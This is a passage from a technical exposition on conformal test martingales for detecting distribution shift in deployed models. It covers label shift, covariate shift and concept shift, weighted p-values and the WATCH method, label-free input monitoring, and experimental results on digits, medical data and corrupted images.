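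Suppose the bag holds three 7s and two 1s, and the label score ranks 7 as the stranger label. The last slip is a 7 with probability 3/5, in which case its label p-value is uniform between 0 and 0.6. Otherwise it is uniform between 0.6 and 1. Overall, the label p-value is therefore uniform between 0 and 1. It doesn't depend on which slip with that label was drawn, because they all have the same label score. If the label is 7, each of the three 7s is equally likely to be the last slip, whatever the label p-value was, so the label-conditional p-value is uniform too. The same reasoning applies to the four slips that remain after the last one is removed. Each p-value is uniform given all those already determined, so they are all independent. The argument needs scores that do not depend on the order of the slips still in the bag.

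Because the two streams are jointly independent, the product of the two martingales is itself a valid test of exchangeability. Its log wealth is the sum of the two log wealths, so each part of the evidence belongs to one martingale. The KL divergence of a shift splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \mathrm{KL}(P_1^Y \,\|\, P_0^Y) + \sum_y P_1(y)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_1^{X \mid y} \,\|\, P_0^{X \mid y})$$

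The first term is the evidence in the labels, and the second is the average evidence within the classes. The table shows how much KL divergence per patient each kind of p-value keeps under three changes in the hospital.

| Change | Fever, all patients ranked together | Fever, ranked within the class | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate rises from 10% to 30% | 0.035 | 0 | 0.154 |
| Fever rate among septic patients falls from 80% to 50% | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0 |
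| Both | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.154 |

In the last row, the two changes almost cancel when the hospital ranks all patients together, because the overall fever rate moves only from 26% to 29%. By the idealised formula, an ordinary martingale on fever would need about 1,300 patients to reach a wealth of 20, while the product would need about 14.

The middle column assumes a bettor who bets only on septic patients. Betting the same way on every patient's label-conditional p-value would give only 0.023 in the last row instead of 0.067, because the other patients' uniform p-values dilute the evidence. Theorem 2 allows the bettor to look at a patient's label p-value before deciding how to bet on the label-conditional one. Here the label p-value is below 0.1 only for septic patients, so the bettor can use it to bet only on them.

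If only the sepsis rate changes, the class-conditional martingale gradually shrinks, which lowers the product. The average of the two martingales is also valid here and limits this effect. A hospital that wants to know which part changed can test the two martingales separately, each against a threshold of 40 instead of 20.

### The digit experiment

Vovk tried the split on the 9,298 US Postal Service digits in their original order. He first scored each image by the distance to the nearest image with a different label divided by the distance to the nearest image with the same label. This ratio is low for strange images. When all the images were ranked together by this score, the martingale had reached a wealth above 10<sup>18</sup>. The class-conditional martingale reached only about 10<sup>10</sup>, and it grew over the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set.

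The label martingale scored each digit by the average score of its images. It ended higher than the ordinary martingale, so a change in the mix of digits was enough to explain everything the ordinary martingale had detected. The product therefore exceeded 10<sup>28</sup>, and was higher than the ordinary martingale from about the 3,000th image.

The split between the class-conditional and label martingales depended on the score. When Vovk squared the same-label distance in the ratio, the class-conditional martingale grew much more and the label martingale grew less. Dropping the different-label distance strengthened both effects. The digits and their order were the same each time, so a smaller change in the mix of digits cannot explain the weaker label evidence. The label martingale bets only on small p-values, so it grows when digits with strange average scores become more common, and the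 score determines which digits those are. A label martingale may therefore stay low simply because its score puts the labels in an unhelpful order.

Under Theorem 2, the two martingales can use different scores. Vovk multiplied the label martingale based on the ratio score by the class-conditional martingale based on the same-label distance, and the product reached 5.16 × 10<sup>43</sup>.

That figure is the best of several combinations tried on the same data, and Vovk admits that he chose the two betting parameters (0.01 and 0.001) because they performed reasonably on these digits. This matters little because even if he had picked the best of a million fixed combinations, dividing by a million to allow for the choice would leave more than 10<sup>37</sup>.

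He also admits that both martingales used the same random seed, although the theorem requires independent random numbers. This matters mostly at the start, because the random number alone determines the label-conditional p-value of the first image in a class, but changes later p-values by less than 0.01 once the class has more than 100 images. Vovk likewise argues that the dependence on the seed is weak.

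In a revised version from April 2021, Vovk fixed the problem by setting the seed only once for the whole program. He also changed the score to the distance to the nearest image of any label, and the bet to the Simple Jumper with a jumping rate of 10%, again chosen partly for its performance on these digits. The class-conditional martingale now reached about 10<sup>55</sup> and the product exceeded 10<sup>93</sup>, so the label martingale was about 10<sup>38</sup>. Most of the evidence was now within the classes, whereas in the first experiment most of it was in the labels. These shares depend on the score and bet used, so they don't measure how much of the underlying change is label shift and how much is change within the classes.

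The label martingale was also more volatile than the others. All images of the same digit tie, so random tie-breaking spreads each p-value over roughly a tenth of the interval [0, 1]. On shuffled digits, every martingale's wealth fell quickly, as it should. To check his code, Vovk simulated 100 million runs of 100 observations each for the ordinary, class-conditional and label martingales. The average final wealth was within 0.0005 of 1 for all three, while the median was about 0.43.

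### Acting on the split

Vovk worries more about class-conditional shift because it invalidates ROC analysis. An ROC curve plots the share of septic patients that a model flags against the share of other patients it flags, for every cut-off. Both shares are proportions within a class, so a pure label shift leaves the curve unchanged. The hospital may want a new cut-off, but it can still use the old curve to see which trade-offs are available. After a class-conditional shift, the old curve may be wrong.

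A label shift still makes the predicted risks wrong, but a simple formula corrects them. The hospital multiplies the model's probability for each label by $w(y)$, the label's new frequency divided by its old one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the sepsis rate goes from 10% to 30%, the weights are 3 for sepsis and 0.78 for no sepsis, and the risk for a feverish patient rises from 31% to 63%.

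*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a betting test of whether new patients support such a correction. For each patient, the test multiplies the wealth by the corrected probability of the actual label, divided by the original probability. If a feverish patient turns out to be septic, it multiplies the wealth by 2.05, and otherwise by 0.53. The log wealth is therefore the total improvement in the model's log score, which many teams already track. In this example, the log wealth would grow by about 0.12 per patient on average, so the wealth would reach 20 after about 25 patients.

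This test relies on stronger assumptions than a conformal martingale does. Its null hypothesis is that the original model's probabilities are correct, so a badly calibrated model can cause a rejection without any shift. The hospital must also fix the weights before the test begins or estimate them from separate patients. Even then, the test can fail to reject a correction that is in the right direction but of the wrong size.

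The correction formula also assumes that symptoms within each class have stayed the same. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) makes the same assumption when it tests for label shift, so that any change in the inputs must come from a change in the label frequencies. The class-conditional martingale can test this assumption, but it may stay low even when the symptoms have changed, because its score or bet can miss the change.

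An alarm from the label martingale doesn't show that the model has become worse. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* simulated a rise in one class's share from 10% to 45% and another from 50% to 85%. Only the second rise substantially increased the classifier's error rate, but ordinary conformal martingales behaved much the same in both cases.

Class-conditional martingales can also help train a model. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* trains a network to tell low digits from high ones in images coloured red or green. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in the first half of the training data and 60% in the second half, so the mix of colours within each class changes halfway through. Training penalises the network if a class-conditional martingale on its internal features grows, which pushes it to ignore colour. At test time, when the colour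 matches the label only 10% of the time, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell sharply, while the penalised network did about as well as another method that was given the point at which the colours changed.

### Other groupings, and the cost of rare ones

Vovk points out that any function of the observation with finitely many values, such as the patient's sex, can replace the label in this argument. Methods of this kind are called Mondrian, after the painter of rectangles, because they divide the data into separate blocks. The name goes back to "Mondrian Confidence Machine", by Vovk, David Lindsay, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, in *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*. *Testing Exchangeability*, a chapter of the textbook by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2022), has a section on detecting particular kinds of deviation from exchangeability.

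Grouping by type of admission reveals that planned patients and emergencies have swapped error distributions, which left the pooled errors unchanged. Before the swap, errors were up to 1 day for planned patients and up to 2 days for emergencies. When patients are ranked within their own group, the average p-value is now 0.25 for planned patients and 0.75 for emergencies.

The average over both groups is still 0.5, so a linear bet that is the same for every patient would miss the swap even with Mondrian p-values. A bettor who uses $e = -1$ for planned patients and $e = 1$ for emergencies would gain about 0.2 in log capital per patient and reach a capital of 20 after about 15 patients. Separate bets for each group are valid because the p-values are uniform even when every patient's group is known.

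Finer groups leave fewer observations to rank against. Online label-conditional p-values are exactly uniform however small the class, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but shifts become harder to detect. The first observation in a class gets a purely random p-value, and even if the fourth is the most extreme so far, its p-value is a random number between 0 and 0.25.

Suppose every new member of a class is stranger than all the old ones, and a bettor uses the linear bet with $e = -1$. If the class had 100 members before the change, the average wealth reaches 20 after 8 new members. If the class had three, it takes 27 new members, because they soon outnumber the old ones and are mostly ranked against each other. If the class accounts for 1% of patients, seeing 27 new members takes about 2,700 patients.

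Classes this small are common in datasets with many categories. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) explains that in plant identification, training uses up most examples of rare species and leaves few or none for calibration. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports that the median class has three held-out examples in Pl@ntNet-300K, a plant photograph dataset, and two in iNaturalist-2018, which covers many kinds of species.

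One remedy is to merge similar classes. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) describes Cluster, a method that groups classes with similar score distributions and calibrates each group together. Merging makes a martingale sensitive to some label shift again, because a change in the mix of classes within a group can change the group's scores. Such a change has no effect if the merged classes have the same score distribution, so score similarity is the right criterion for grouping here too. The hospital should form the groups from data collected before the monitored stream begins.

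*Predicted Class Correction* deals with classes that have no held-out examples. It learns from the better-represented classes how a class's threshold relates to the model's parameters, and uses this to predict the missing thresholds. This can improve prediction sets, but it doesn't give a martingale the exactly uniform p-values it needs.

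## Separating covariate shift from concept shift

Ranking each patient only against others with the same label removes the effect of changing label frequencies. Ranking within groups rarely works when the mix of inputs changes, because too few patients have identical inputs to form a group. The hospital can instead rank each new patient against all earlier patients, giving more weight to those whose kind has become more common.

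Without such a correction, a martingale on residuals cannot distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. In the earlier example, where residuals vary twice as much among over-65s, a rise in the share of over-65s from 50% to 80% gave 15.5% of patients a p-value below 0.1 on the absolute residual, instead of 10%. The p-values would have exactly the same distribution if the age mix stayed the same but a new infection made the stays of 60% of younger patients as unpredictable as those of older ones, because 80% of all residuals would again come from the wider distribution. But the hospital needs new data on its younger patients only in the second case, since in the first the model is as accurate as ever for each age group.

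Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, used simulated streams to measure the effects of this confusion. After a pure covariate shift, retraining at every alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.002. A detector that monitored only the inputs detected the covariate shift after 1,000 observations but missed every concept shift.

### Weighting the reference sample

Let $w(x)$ be the density of inputs after the change divided by their density before it. When the share of over-65s goes from 50% to 80%, $w$ is 1.6 for patients over 65 and 0.4 for the rest. If we draw one patient from before the change and one from after, and exactly one of them is over 65, the odds that this is the later patient are 0.8 × 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.5, or 4 to 1, the ratio of the two weights. In general, if the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ has not changed, then in a group with one patient from after the change and the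 rest from before, each member is the later one with probability proportional to its weight.

The weighted conformal p-value replaces the count of higher scores with their total weight:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{s_i > s_n\} + \theta_n \sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{s_i = s_n\}}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

Here $i$ runs over the reference sample and the new patient, and equal weights give the ordinary p-value. A new error of 3 days, ranked against errors of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 4 days, had an ordinary p-value of 0.28 with $\theta = 0.4$. If the patients with errors of 1.5, 3 and 4 days are over 65, the weights add up to 5.6 and the weighted p-value is (1.6 + 0.4 × 1.6)/5.6 = 0.40, which is higher because a three-day error is less unusual in an older population.

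*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced these weights to restore the coverage of prediction sets. In WATCH, Prinster and colleagues bet on the weighted p-values. Instead of exchangeability, the resulting martingale tests the null hypothesis that the inputs have changed in the way the weights describe and that $Y$ given $X$ has not changed. In the age example, over-65s now carry 80% of the reference sample's weight, so the weighted p-values are uniform after the covariate shift. The infection leaves the age mix and therefore the weights unchanged, so 15.5% of patients still get a p-value below 0.1 and the martingale can grow.

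An alarm can also mean that the weights are wrong. The null hypothesis combines two claims, and rejecting it doesn't show which one is false.

### Two martingales and a diagnosis

WATCH needs no advance information about whether or how the inputs will change. It starts with equal weights and runs a second, ordinary conformal martingale on the inputs alone, with the distance to the nearest neighbour as the score. When this input martingale crosses a threshold, WATCH fixes the reference sample and starts training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using the classifier's odds as weights. The classifier keeps learning as patients arrive and needs no labels.

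Prinster and colleagues read a diagnosis from the two martingales together.

| Weighted martingale | Input martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No shift detected |
| No alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift that the weights have corrected |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Alarm | No alarm | Concept shift |

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses one martingale on a system's inputs and another on its outputs. Its example is an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A failing camera changes the images but not the distribution of the plane's deviations from the centreline, while a new airport changes both. Each martingale bets on a neural network's guesses about whether samples are old or recent. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so 13 correct guesses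 in a row are enough to reach 100. In a flight simulator, the average detection delay over 100 trials was 14.9 steps for camera noise and 21.7 for a new airport, compared with 38.1 and 62.8 for conformal martingales. This design can distinguish between causes of a change in the inputs, but it cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, because the system's outputs depend only on its inputs.

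### When weighted p-values are independent

Ville's inequality applies to the weighted martingale only if a bettor cannot predict the next p-value from the earlier ones. The first versions of the WATCH paper stated that exact weights make the p-values independent and uniform for any data distribution. In a later revision, Prinster and colleagues withdrew that claim and gave a counterexample with three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. The third is another fair toss if the first two agree, and repeats the second if they differ.

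Each p-value in this example is exactly uniform, but the second one helps predict the third. When the second p-value is below 1/2, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. Someone who bets on a small third p-value only in those cases gains 8.3% per bet on average, even though the null hypothesis is true and the weights are exact.

The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency: the distribution of the next observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. The coin example breaks this condition because 0 then 1 leads to a different third value from 1 then 0. The condition always holds under the covariate-shift null, where observations are independent, so the correction does not affect the experiments. A review of the theory using Claude Opus 5, an AI model, revealed the gap in the original theorem.

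A second gap does affect practice. WATCH fixes the reference sample when adaptation starts, so the theorem directly covers only the first p-value after that. Prinster and colleagues suggest either drawing a fresh reference sample for every observation or assuming that the sample is large enough for its scores to match their true distribution. With the second option, an alarm may also mean that the reference sample was too small.

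### What the experiments found

Prinster and colleagues tested a harmless covariate shift on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health dataset with 33,005 records and 107 inputs. They used a third of the records for training and another third as the reference sample, with the absolute residual as the score. They monitored 3,000 test observations in all, over 200 random seeds, and after the first 500 they sampled younger and better-educated people more often. Coverage of the ordinary 90% intervals rose above 90% because these people were easier to predict, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted intervals became narrower while keeping their coverage, and the weighted martingale raised no alarm.

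They also brightened images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With the mildest corruption and more than half of the images still clean, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. At level 3, with 40% clean images, the weighted martingale rose but stayed below the threshold, and at level 5, with 30% clean, it raised an alarm. Over all types of corruption, the weighted martingale gave about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary one at level 1, and at level 5 its average delay was 130 images, compared with 170 for the ordinary one. These results are weaker evidence for the weights than the survey results, because the researchers mixed some corrupted images into the clean validation data to help the classifier, and this mixing alone makes later corrupted images look less strange.

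In the concept-shift experiment, the labels changed as a function of some of the inputs, starting 100 observations after deployment. The table compares the martingales with the loss-tracking test from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, which bets that prediction sets miss the true label more often than they should. It gives the average detection delay over 200 seeds at a 1% false-alarm level.

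| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Loss tracking on weighted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductivity | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

The weights barely slow detection here, but they don't explain the advantage over loss tracking, which the ordinary martingale shares. That advantage probably comes partly from using the size of each error, since loss tracking records only hits and misses. For the hospital's new discharge policy, recording only misses leaves a KL divergence of 0.11, so it would take about 28 patients to reach a wealth of 20, compared with 18 for the absolute residual. The rest of the gap has other causes, including the extra held-out data that loss tracking needs to bound the original error rate.

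Most of the weighted method's advantage in detection delay disappears under a weaker guarantee that limits only how often false alarms occur on average. On the medical data, its delay was then 102 observations, compared with 111 for the online version of loss tracking. The delays were 156 and 154 on bike sharing, and 143 and 193 on superconductivity. The weighted method still ran much faster, taking 0.7 seconds on the medical data compared with 82 seconds for online loss tracking.

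WATCH did less well in Oda's comparison on simulated streams of 20,000 observations, with any change halfway through. In the STAGGER streams, the rule linking inputs to labels changes completely, and Oda's re-implementation of WATCH raised an alarm within 34 to 51 observations. In the SEA streams, only a decision threshold moves. WATCH missed three of five such shifts and took 821 and 5,506 observations to detect the others. The difference fits the theory, because the SEA change is small. On SEA, a model that never adapted scored 0.867, against 0.917 with retraining. On STAGGER, the scores were 0.604 and 0.862.

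The false alarms are more worrying. On two of five streams without a shift, the re-implementation raised an alarm at every threshold up to 10,000. Oda attributes this to unstable weights. If a classifier finds accidental differences between old and new inputs, the weights describe a covariate shift that never happened. The null hypothesis is then false, so Ville's inequality no longer bounds the probability of a false alarm. These figures come from Oda's code and protocol, in a paper that proposes a rival method.

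The rival method trains two classifiers to distinguish old observations from new ones, one using only the inputs and the other using both inputs and labels. The improvement from adding the labels measures the change in $Y$ given $X$, and in theory it is zero under a pure covariate shift. In Oda's tests, the method raised no false alarms, missed no shifts and classified every shift correctly, but its delays ranged from 500 to 1,650 observations.

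### Too little overlap

The weights can work only if the old data contain enough patients like the new ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the error in the weighted distribution of reference scores shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size if and only if $K^2$, the average of $w(x)^2$ over the old data, is finite, regardless of the largest value of $w$.

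As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted observations are about as informative as $n/K^2$ unweighted ones. In the age example $K^2$ is 1.36, so 1,000 reference patients are equivalent to about 735. If instead the mean of a single normally distributed input moves by $\delta$ standard deviations, $K^2$ is $e^{\delta^2}$, and 1,000 patients are equivalent to about 370 after a move of one standard deviation, 18 after two and less than one after three. If the input's standard deviation doubles, $K^2$ is infinite. For scores unrelated to the input, the error then shrinks with roughly the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many patients.

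An extreme covariate shift does not by itself make the weighted martingale grow. If the input moves by five standard deviations, a typical new patient has a weight of about 270,000, while 1,000 reference patients usually have a combined weight well under 1,000. The new patient therefore has nearly all the weight. Because the patient's score ties with itself, the p-value is almost equal to the random number $\theta$, which is uniform whatever the patient's residual.

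WATCH avoids this blind spot by setting $\theta$ to 0 when the new patient's share of the weight is at least 10% (for 90% prediction sets), since the set then contains every possible label and is useless. In the example, this pushes the p-value close to 0 and makes the wealth grow. The alarm for an extreme covariate shift therefore comes from a deliberate penalty, and the penalised p-values would not be uniform even under the null hypothesis.

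Overlap also depends on the classifier. In one simulated example, no straight line could separate old inputs from new ones. Logistic regression produced poor weights, and the martingale raised an alarm. When a small neural network replaced it, the martingale adapted and raised no alarm on the same data.

### Mistaken diagnoses

WATCH's diagnosis is least reliable when the distributions of $X$ and of $Y$ given $X$ change together. Suppose the share of over-65s rises to 80% in the same month that the new discharge policy begins. The input martingale raises an alarm and the weights correct for age, but the weighted martingale also raises an alarm because stays are longer than predicted. WATCH attributes both alarms to an extreme covariate shift, so the hospital might collect more data on older patients even though every patient's expected stay has changed.

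The hospital can check the weights before accepting that reading. In this example $K^2$ is only 1.36 and no patient has a large share of the weight, so the covariate shift is far from extreme and a concept shift is the more likely cause. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) gives a formal test that continuously checks whether the weighted old inputs match the new ones to within a chosen tolerance. If they match and the weighted martingale still grows, the cause is probably a change in the distribution of $Y$ given $X$. The test requires the hospital to fix the weights before monitoring, whereas WATCH updates them with every patient.

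No such check can help when the old and new samples have almost no overlap. If the inputs alone almost perfectly reveal which sample a patient came from, the samples contain almost no comparable patients, so the data cannot show whether $Y$ given $X$ has changed. Oda's monitor has a separate output for this case, "incomparable", which calls for collecting data or choosing a new reference sample.

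WATCH can also mistake a covariate shift for a concept shift. If older and younger patients lie equally close to their nearest neighbours, the age mix can change without affecting the input martingale's score. Adaptation then never starts, the absolute residuals grow, and WATCH diagnoses a concept shift. "Concept shift" in the table therefore means that the residuals changed and one particular input score did not.

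### Betting on the label given the inputs

No weights are needed if the bet is only on the label given the inputs. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (2026) gives a test of whether two responses have the same distribution given the same inputs, and the test can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. To monitor a model, one response can be the patient's actual stay and the other a draw from the model's predicted distribution. The test can then reject because the model is poor, even without any shift, as in Choi's test of label-shift corrections.

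Venn–Abers prediction is another option for binary labels. It turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by fitting a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Observations on the same step form a group, and the predicted probability is the share of the group with a positive label. Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2023), in *Venn-ABERS Testing for Change Point Detection*, bet that these probabilities are too low for one of the labels. With their settings, if 20% of a group are septic, a new septic patient in the group multiplies the wealth by 0.75 + 0.25/0.2 = 2 and any other patient multiplies it by 0.75, so the average multiplier over the group is 1.

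If more high-risk patients arrive but sepsis is as common as before at each score, this bet gains nothing on average. It should therefore be insensitive to most covariate shifts but respond to concept shifts. This is consistent with Nouretdinov and Gammerman's hypothesis that the method may beat conformal martingales where the inputs cause the label, since $Y$ given $X$ is then the stable mechanism. Label-conditional p-values suit data where the label causes the inputs. Nouretdinov (2025), in *Venn-Abers Testing of Exchangeability*, compared the two approaches and concluded that the method's efficiency depends on the type of causality in the data.

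The evidence from 2023 is thin. Nouretdinov and Gammerman tested the method on records of absence from work, with 20 inputs and a label for whether the person missed more than 3.5 hours. At a threshold of 50, it found six changes in one direction and one in the other. It gave one false alarm on a shuffled copy of the data.

The threshold also means less than it does for a conformal martingale, because the wealth is not a true martingale. Each multiplier is fair on its own, but it depends on the actual observations as well as on the earlier multipliers. *Conformal e-testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2020) shows that such wealth can violate Ville's inequality almost completely. In its example, the bettor stakes everything on the label 1. While every label is 0, the wealth stays at 1, and when the first 1 arrives as observation $n$, the wealth jumps to $n$. If one label in 10,000 is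 a 1, the wealth reaches 100 with probability about 99%, even though the labels are independent and their distribution never changes.

A weaker guarantee has been proved for a procedure that raises repeated alarms. With a threshold of 50, at most one observation in 50 raises a false alarm in the long run. The absence dataset has 740 records, so this bound would allow about 15 false alarms in each direction. It also doesn't strictly cover Nouretdinov and Gammerman's version, which discards the earlier data after each alarm. The evidence for real changes in the absence data is therefore the drop from seven alarms in the original order to one after shuffling.

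## Testing inputs alone when labels are late or missing

Distinguishing covariate shift from concept shift requires labels, which often arrive too late to be of much use. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports delays of 12 to 36 months for loan defaults and 30 to 180 days for fraud, and some labels never arrive. Inputs are available immediately, so many monitors run a martingale on a score that needs no label. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, give a new hospital scanner and a degrading camera lens as examples of changes such a monitor can detect early.

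### What no unlabelled test can detect

Suppose the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ changes while the inputs keep their old distribution, as happens with the hospital's new discharge policy. The alarm of an input-only test depends on the inputs and perhaps on some random numbers for breaking ties. All of these have the same distribution after the change as before it, so for any number of observations

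$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{concept shift}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no shift}) \le \alpha$$

A test at the 5% level therefore raises an alarm in at most 5% of such streams, no matter how large the concept shift or how long the stream. The argument does not use ranks or betting, so it applies to every method that ignores labels, including the input martingale in WATCH.

Only labels can reveal a concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged, whereas a better score can reveal a score-invariant shift of the kind Hallberg Szabadváry describes. *Label-Free Detection* treats the two problems as the same. When Hallberg Szabadváry moved the means from (0, 0) to (20, 10), the shift was purely covariate, so a martingale on the inputs would have raised an alarm almost immediately.

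The KL divergence of the whole observation splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = \mathrm{KL}(P_1^X \,\|\, P_0^X) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_1}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_1^{Y \mid x} \,\|\, P_0^{Y \mid x})\right]$$

Without labels, a bettor's only evidence is in the inputs, and it is measured by $\mathrm{KL}(P_1^X \,\|\, P_0^X)$. This is zero for the discharge policy. In practice, many concept shifts also change the inputs. A new strain that raises the risk for children may bring more children to the hospital, which can make an input martingale grow. The literature on drift calls a change in the inputs virtual drift and a change in $Y$ given $X$ real drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) says that only virtual drift matters in unsupervised settings, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) adds that a mixture of the two is detectable. An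 input martingale can detect such a mixture only through its virtual part.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* checks the limit on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. Flipping the default labels of up to 25% of the loans did not change any of its four label-free measures in any yearly window. None of the measures uses the label, so this result was guaranteed, and the experiment tests the code more than the theory. In the unaltered data, a model trained on loans from 2008 set off the highest alert level in 2011 and every year after that, because the borrowers and the lending standards had changed. Defaults also rose, from 13% of loans in 2009 to 27% in 2017, but the inputs alone could not show whether the same kind of borrower had become riskier or the lender was accepting riskier borrowers.

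### Label shift and the mix of inputs

Label shift does leave a trace in unlabelled data, because the inputs are a mixture of the classes:

$$p(x) = \sum_y P(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

When the class frequencies $P(y)$ change, so does the input distribution $P(x)$, which is a mixture over the classes, unless the classes have the same input distribution or the changes happen to cancel. How much of the change in $P(x)$ the martingale can detect depends on the score.

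Take two equally common classes with a single input each, distributed as $N(-1,1)$ in class −1 and $N(1,1)$ in class +1. The best classifier gives class +1 the probability

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

and answers +1 whenever $x$ is positive. Now the share of class +1 rises from 50% to 80%. The mean input goes from 0 to 0.6, and the likelihood ratio of an input becomes $0.4 + 1.2\,g(x)$. This rises with $x$, so the raw input puts observations in the same order as the likelihood ratio, and no other input score can do better.

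A popular alternative is the entropy of the classifier's output (softmax entropy), which measures how undecided the classifier is. If class $y$ gets the probability $g_y$, the entropy is $-\sum_y g_y \log g_y$. It is 0 when one class gets all the probability and highest when all classes get the same probability. An input of 1.5 gives class +1 a probability of 95%, and an input of −1.5 gives it 5%. The entropy is 0.19 in both cases, because it depends only on $|x|$. The input distributions of the two classes are mirror images of each other, so $|x|$ has the same distribution in both. The distribution of the entropy therefore stays the same whatever the class shares are, even if class −1 disappears.

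| What the monitor scores | KL divergence kept | Observations to reach a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True label | 0.193 | 16 |
| Raw input, or predicted probability of class +1 | 0.104 | 29 |
| Predicted class | 0.086 | 35 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0 | Never, except by luck |

The true label carries more evidence of label shift than the raw input, because label shift also changes the distribution of $Y$ given $X$, which can't be observed without labels.

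The shift that entropy misses here makes the classifier's −1 answers less reliable. They used to be right 84% of the time and are now right only 57% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 84%, because the error rate is the same in both classes, but moving the classifier's cut-off from 0 to −0.69 would raise it to 89%. A monitor that already computes the entropy can detect this shift with little extra computation by also scoring the predicted probability of one class, or of several classes if there are many.

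### Distances, embeddings and recency

The distance to the nearest training input would do no better than entropy in this example. It depends on how densely the training inputs lie around $x$, and with a large training sample that density is almost the same at $x$ and $-x$. The score works when new inputs land where there were few training inputs, as red wines did after training on white ones.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) compared three input-only designs in a flight simulator, where an aircraft taxied along a runway using an outside camera. Morning and afternoon images served as the old data, and evening images arrived in time order, getting darker. Luo and colleagues took one random image from each taxi run, because images from the same run look alike and would not be exchangeable. Each design raised an alarm when its wealth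 reached 100.

| Design | Mean steps to alarm | Missed shifts in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest raw image | 161 | 34 |
| Distance to nearest embedding from a pretrained network | 37 | 1 |
| Classifier of recent against old images | 14 | 0 |

Embeddings help because the pretrained network has already removed much of the pixel detail that differs between any two photographs. The network can also remove the shift, because two images with the same embedding get the same score from any function of the embeddings.

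The recency classifier looks at a new image and an old one in random order and guesses which is newer. If the stream is exchangeable, either image is equally likely to be the newer one, so the guess is right half the time however good the classifier is. The bet is the same as in Hindy and colleagues' aircraft monitor. Each new image then joins the training data for later guesses, so the classifier learns what evening images look like as they arrive. Reaching 100 with this bet takes at least 13 correct guesses, so an average of 14 steps is close to the fastest possible.

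For successive guesses to be fair bets, each old image should appear in at most one pair, because reusing a strange image makes the guesses depend on each other. Luo and colleagues draw the old images at random from a held-back set. This did no visible harm in their 300 runs without a shift, which produced two false alarms.

### Entropy on corrupted images

Entropy does much better when the inputs become hard to classify. Kuang and Xia tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and noise, to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The score was the entropy of a ResNet-20 image classifier's predictions. The reference sample was 20, 30 or 50 clean images, which need no labels, and every later image had the strongest corruption. The table gives the number of corrupted images needed for 80% of 150 trials to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

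| Method | 20 clean images | 30 clean images | 50 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order feature | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Half order, half dispersion | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Ordinary online martingale | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Test of Shaer and colleagues | Not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The ordinary martingale is slow mainly because corrupted images join its reference sample and soon outnumber the clean ones. The order feature needs very little clean data, but the setting is easy because every image has the worst corruption from the start. The 80% mark also pools all 15 kinds of corruption, so a method could reach it while always missing three of them.

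Entropy does not always rise when accuracy falls. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses the same two normal classes as above and adds 1 to every input without changing any label. The class centred at −1 moves to 0, right on the cut-off, so the classifier gets half of it wrong and its accuracy drops from 84% to 74%. The class centred at 1 moves to 2, where the classifier's predictions are very confident, and the average entropy falls from about 0.36 to 0.31. A bettor who expects entropy to rise under a shift would lose money here while the classifier got worse. Even a linear bet that entropy will fall would need well over 100 observations to reach a wealth of 20, compared with about 21 for a bet on the raw input.

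### Late labels

A hospital that eventually gets its labels can run one martingale on the inputs straight away and another on labelled scores as the labels come in, each with a threshold of 40 instead of 20.

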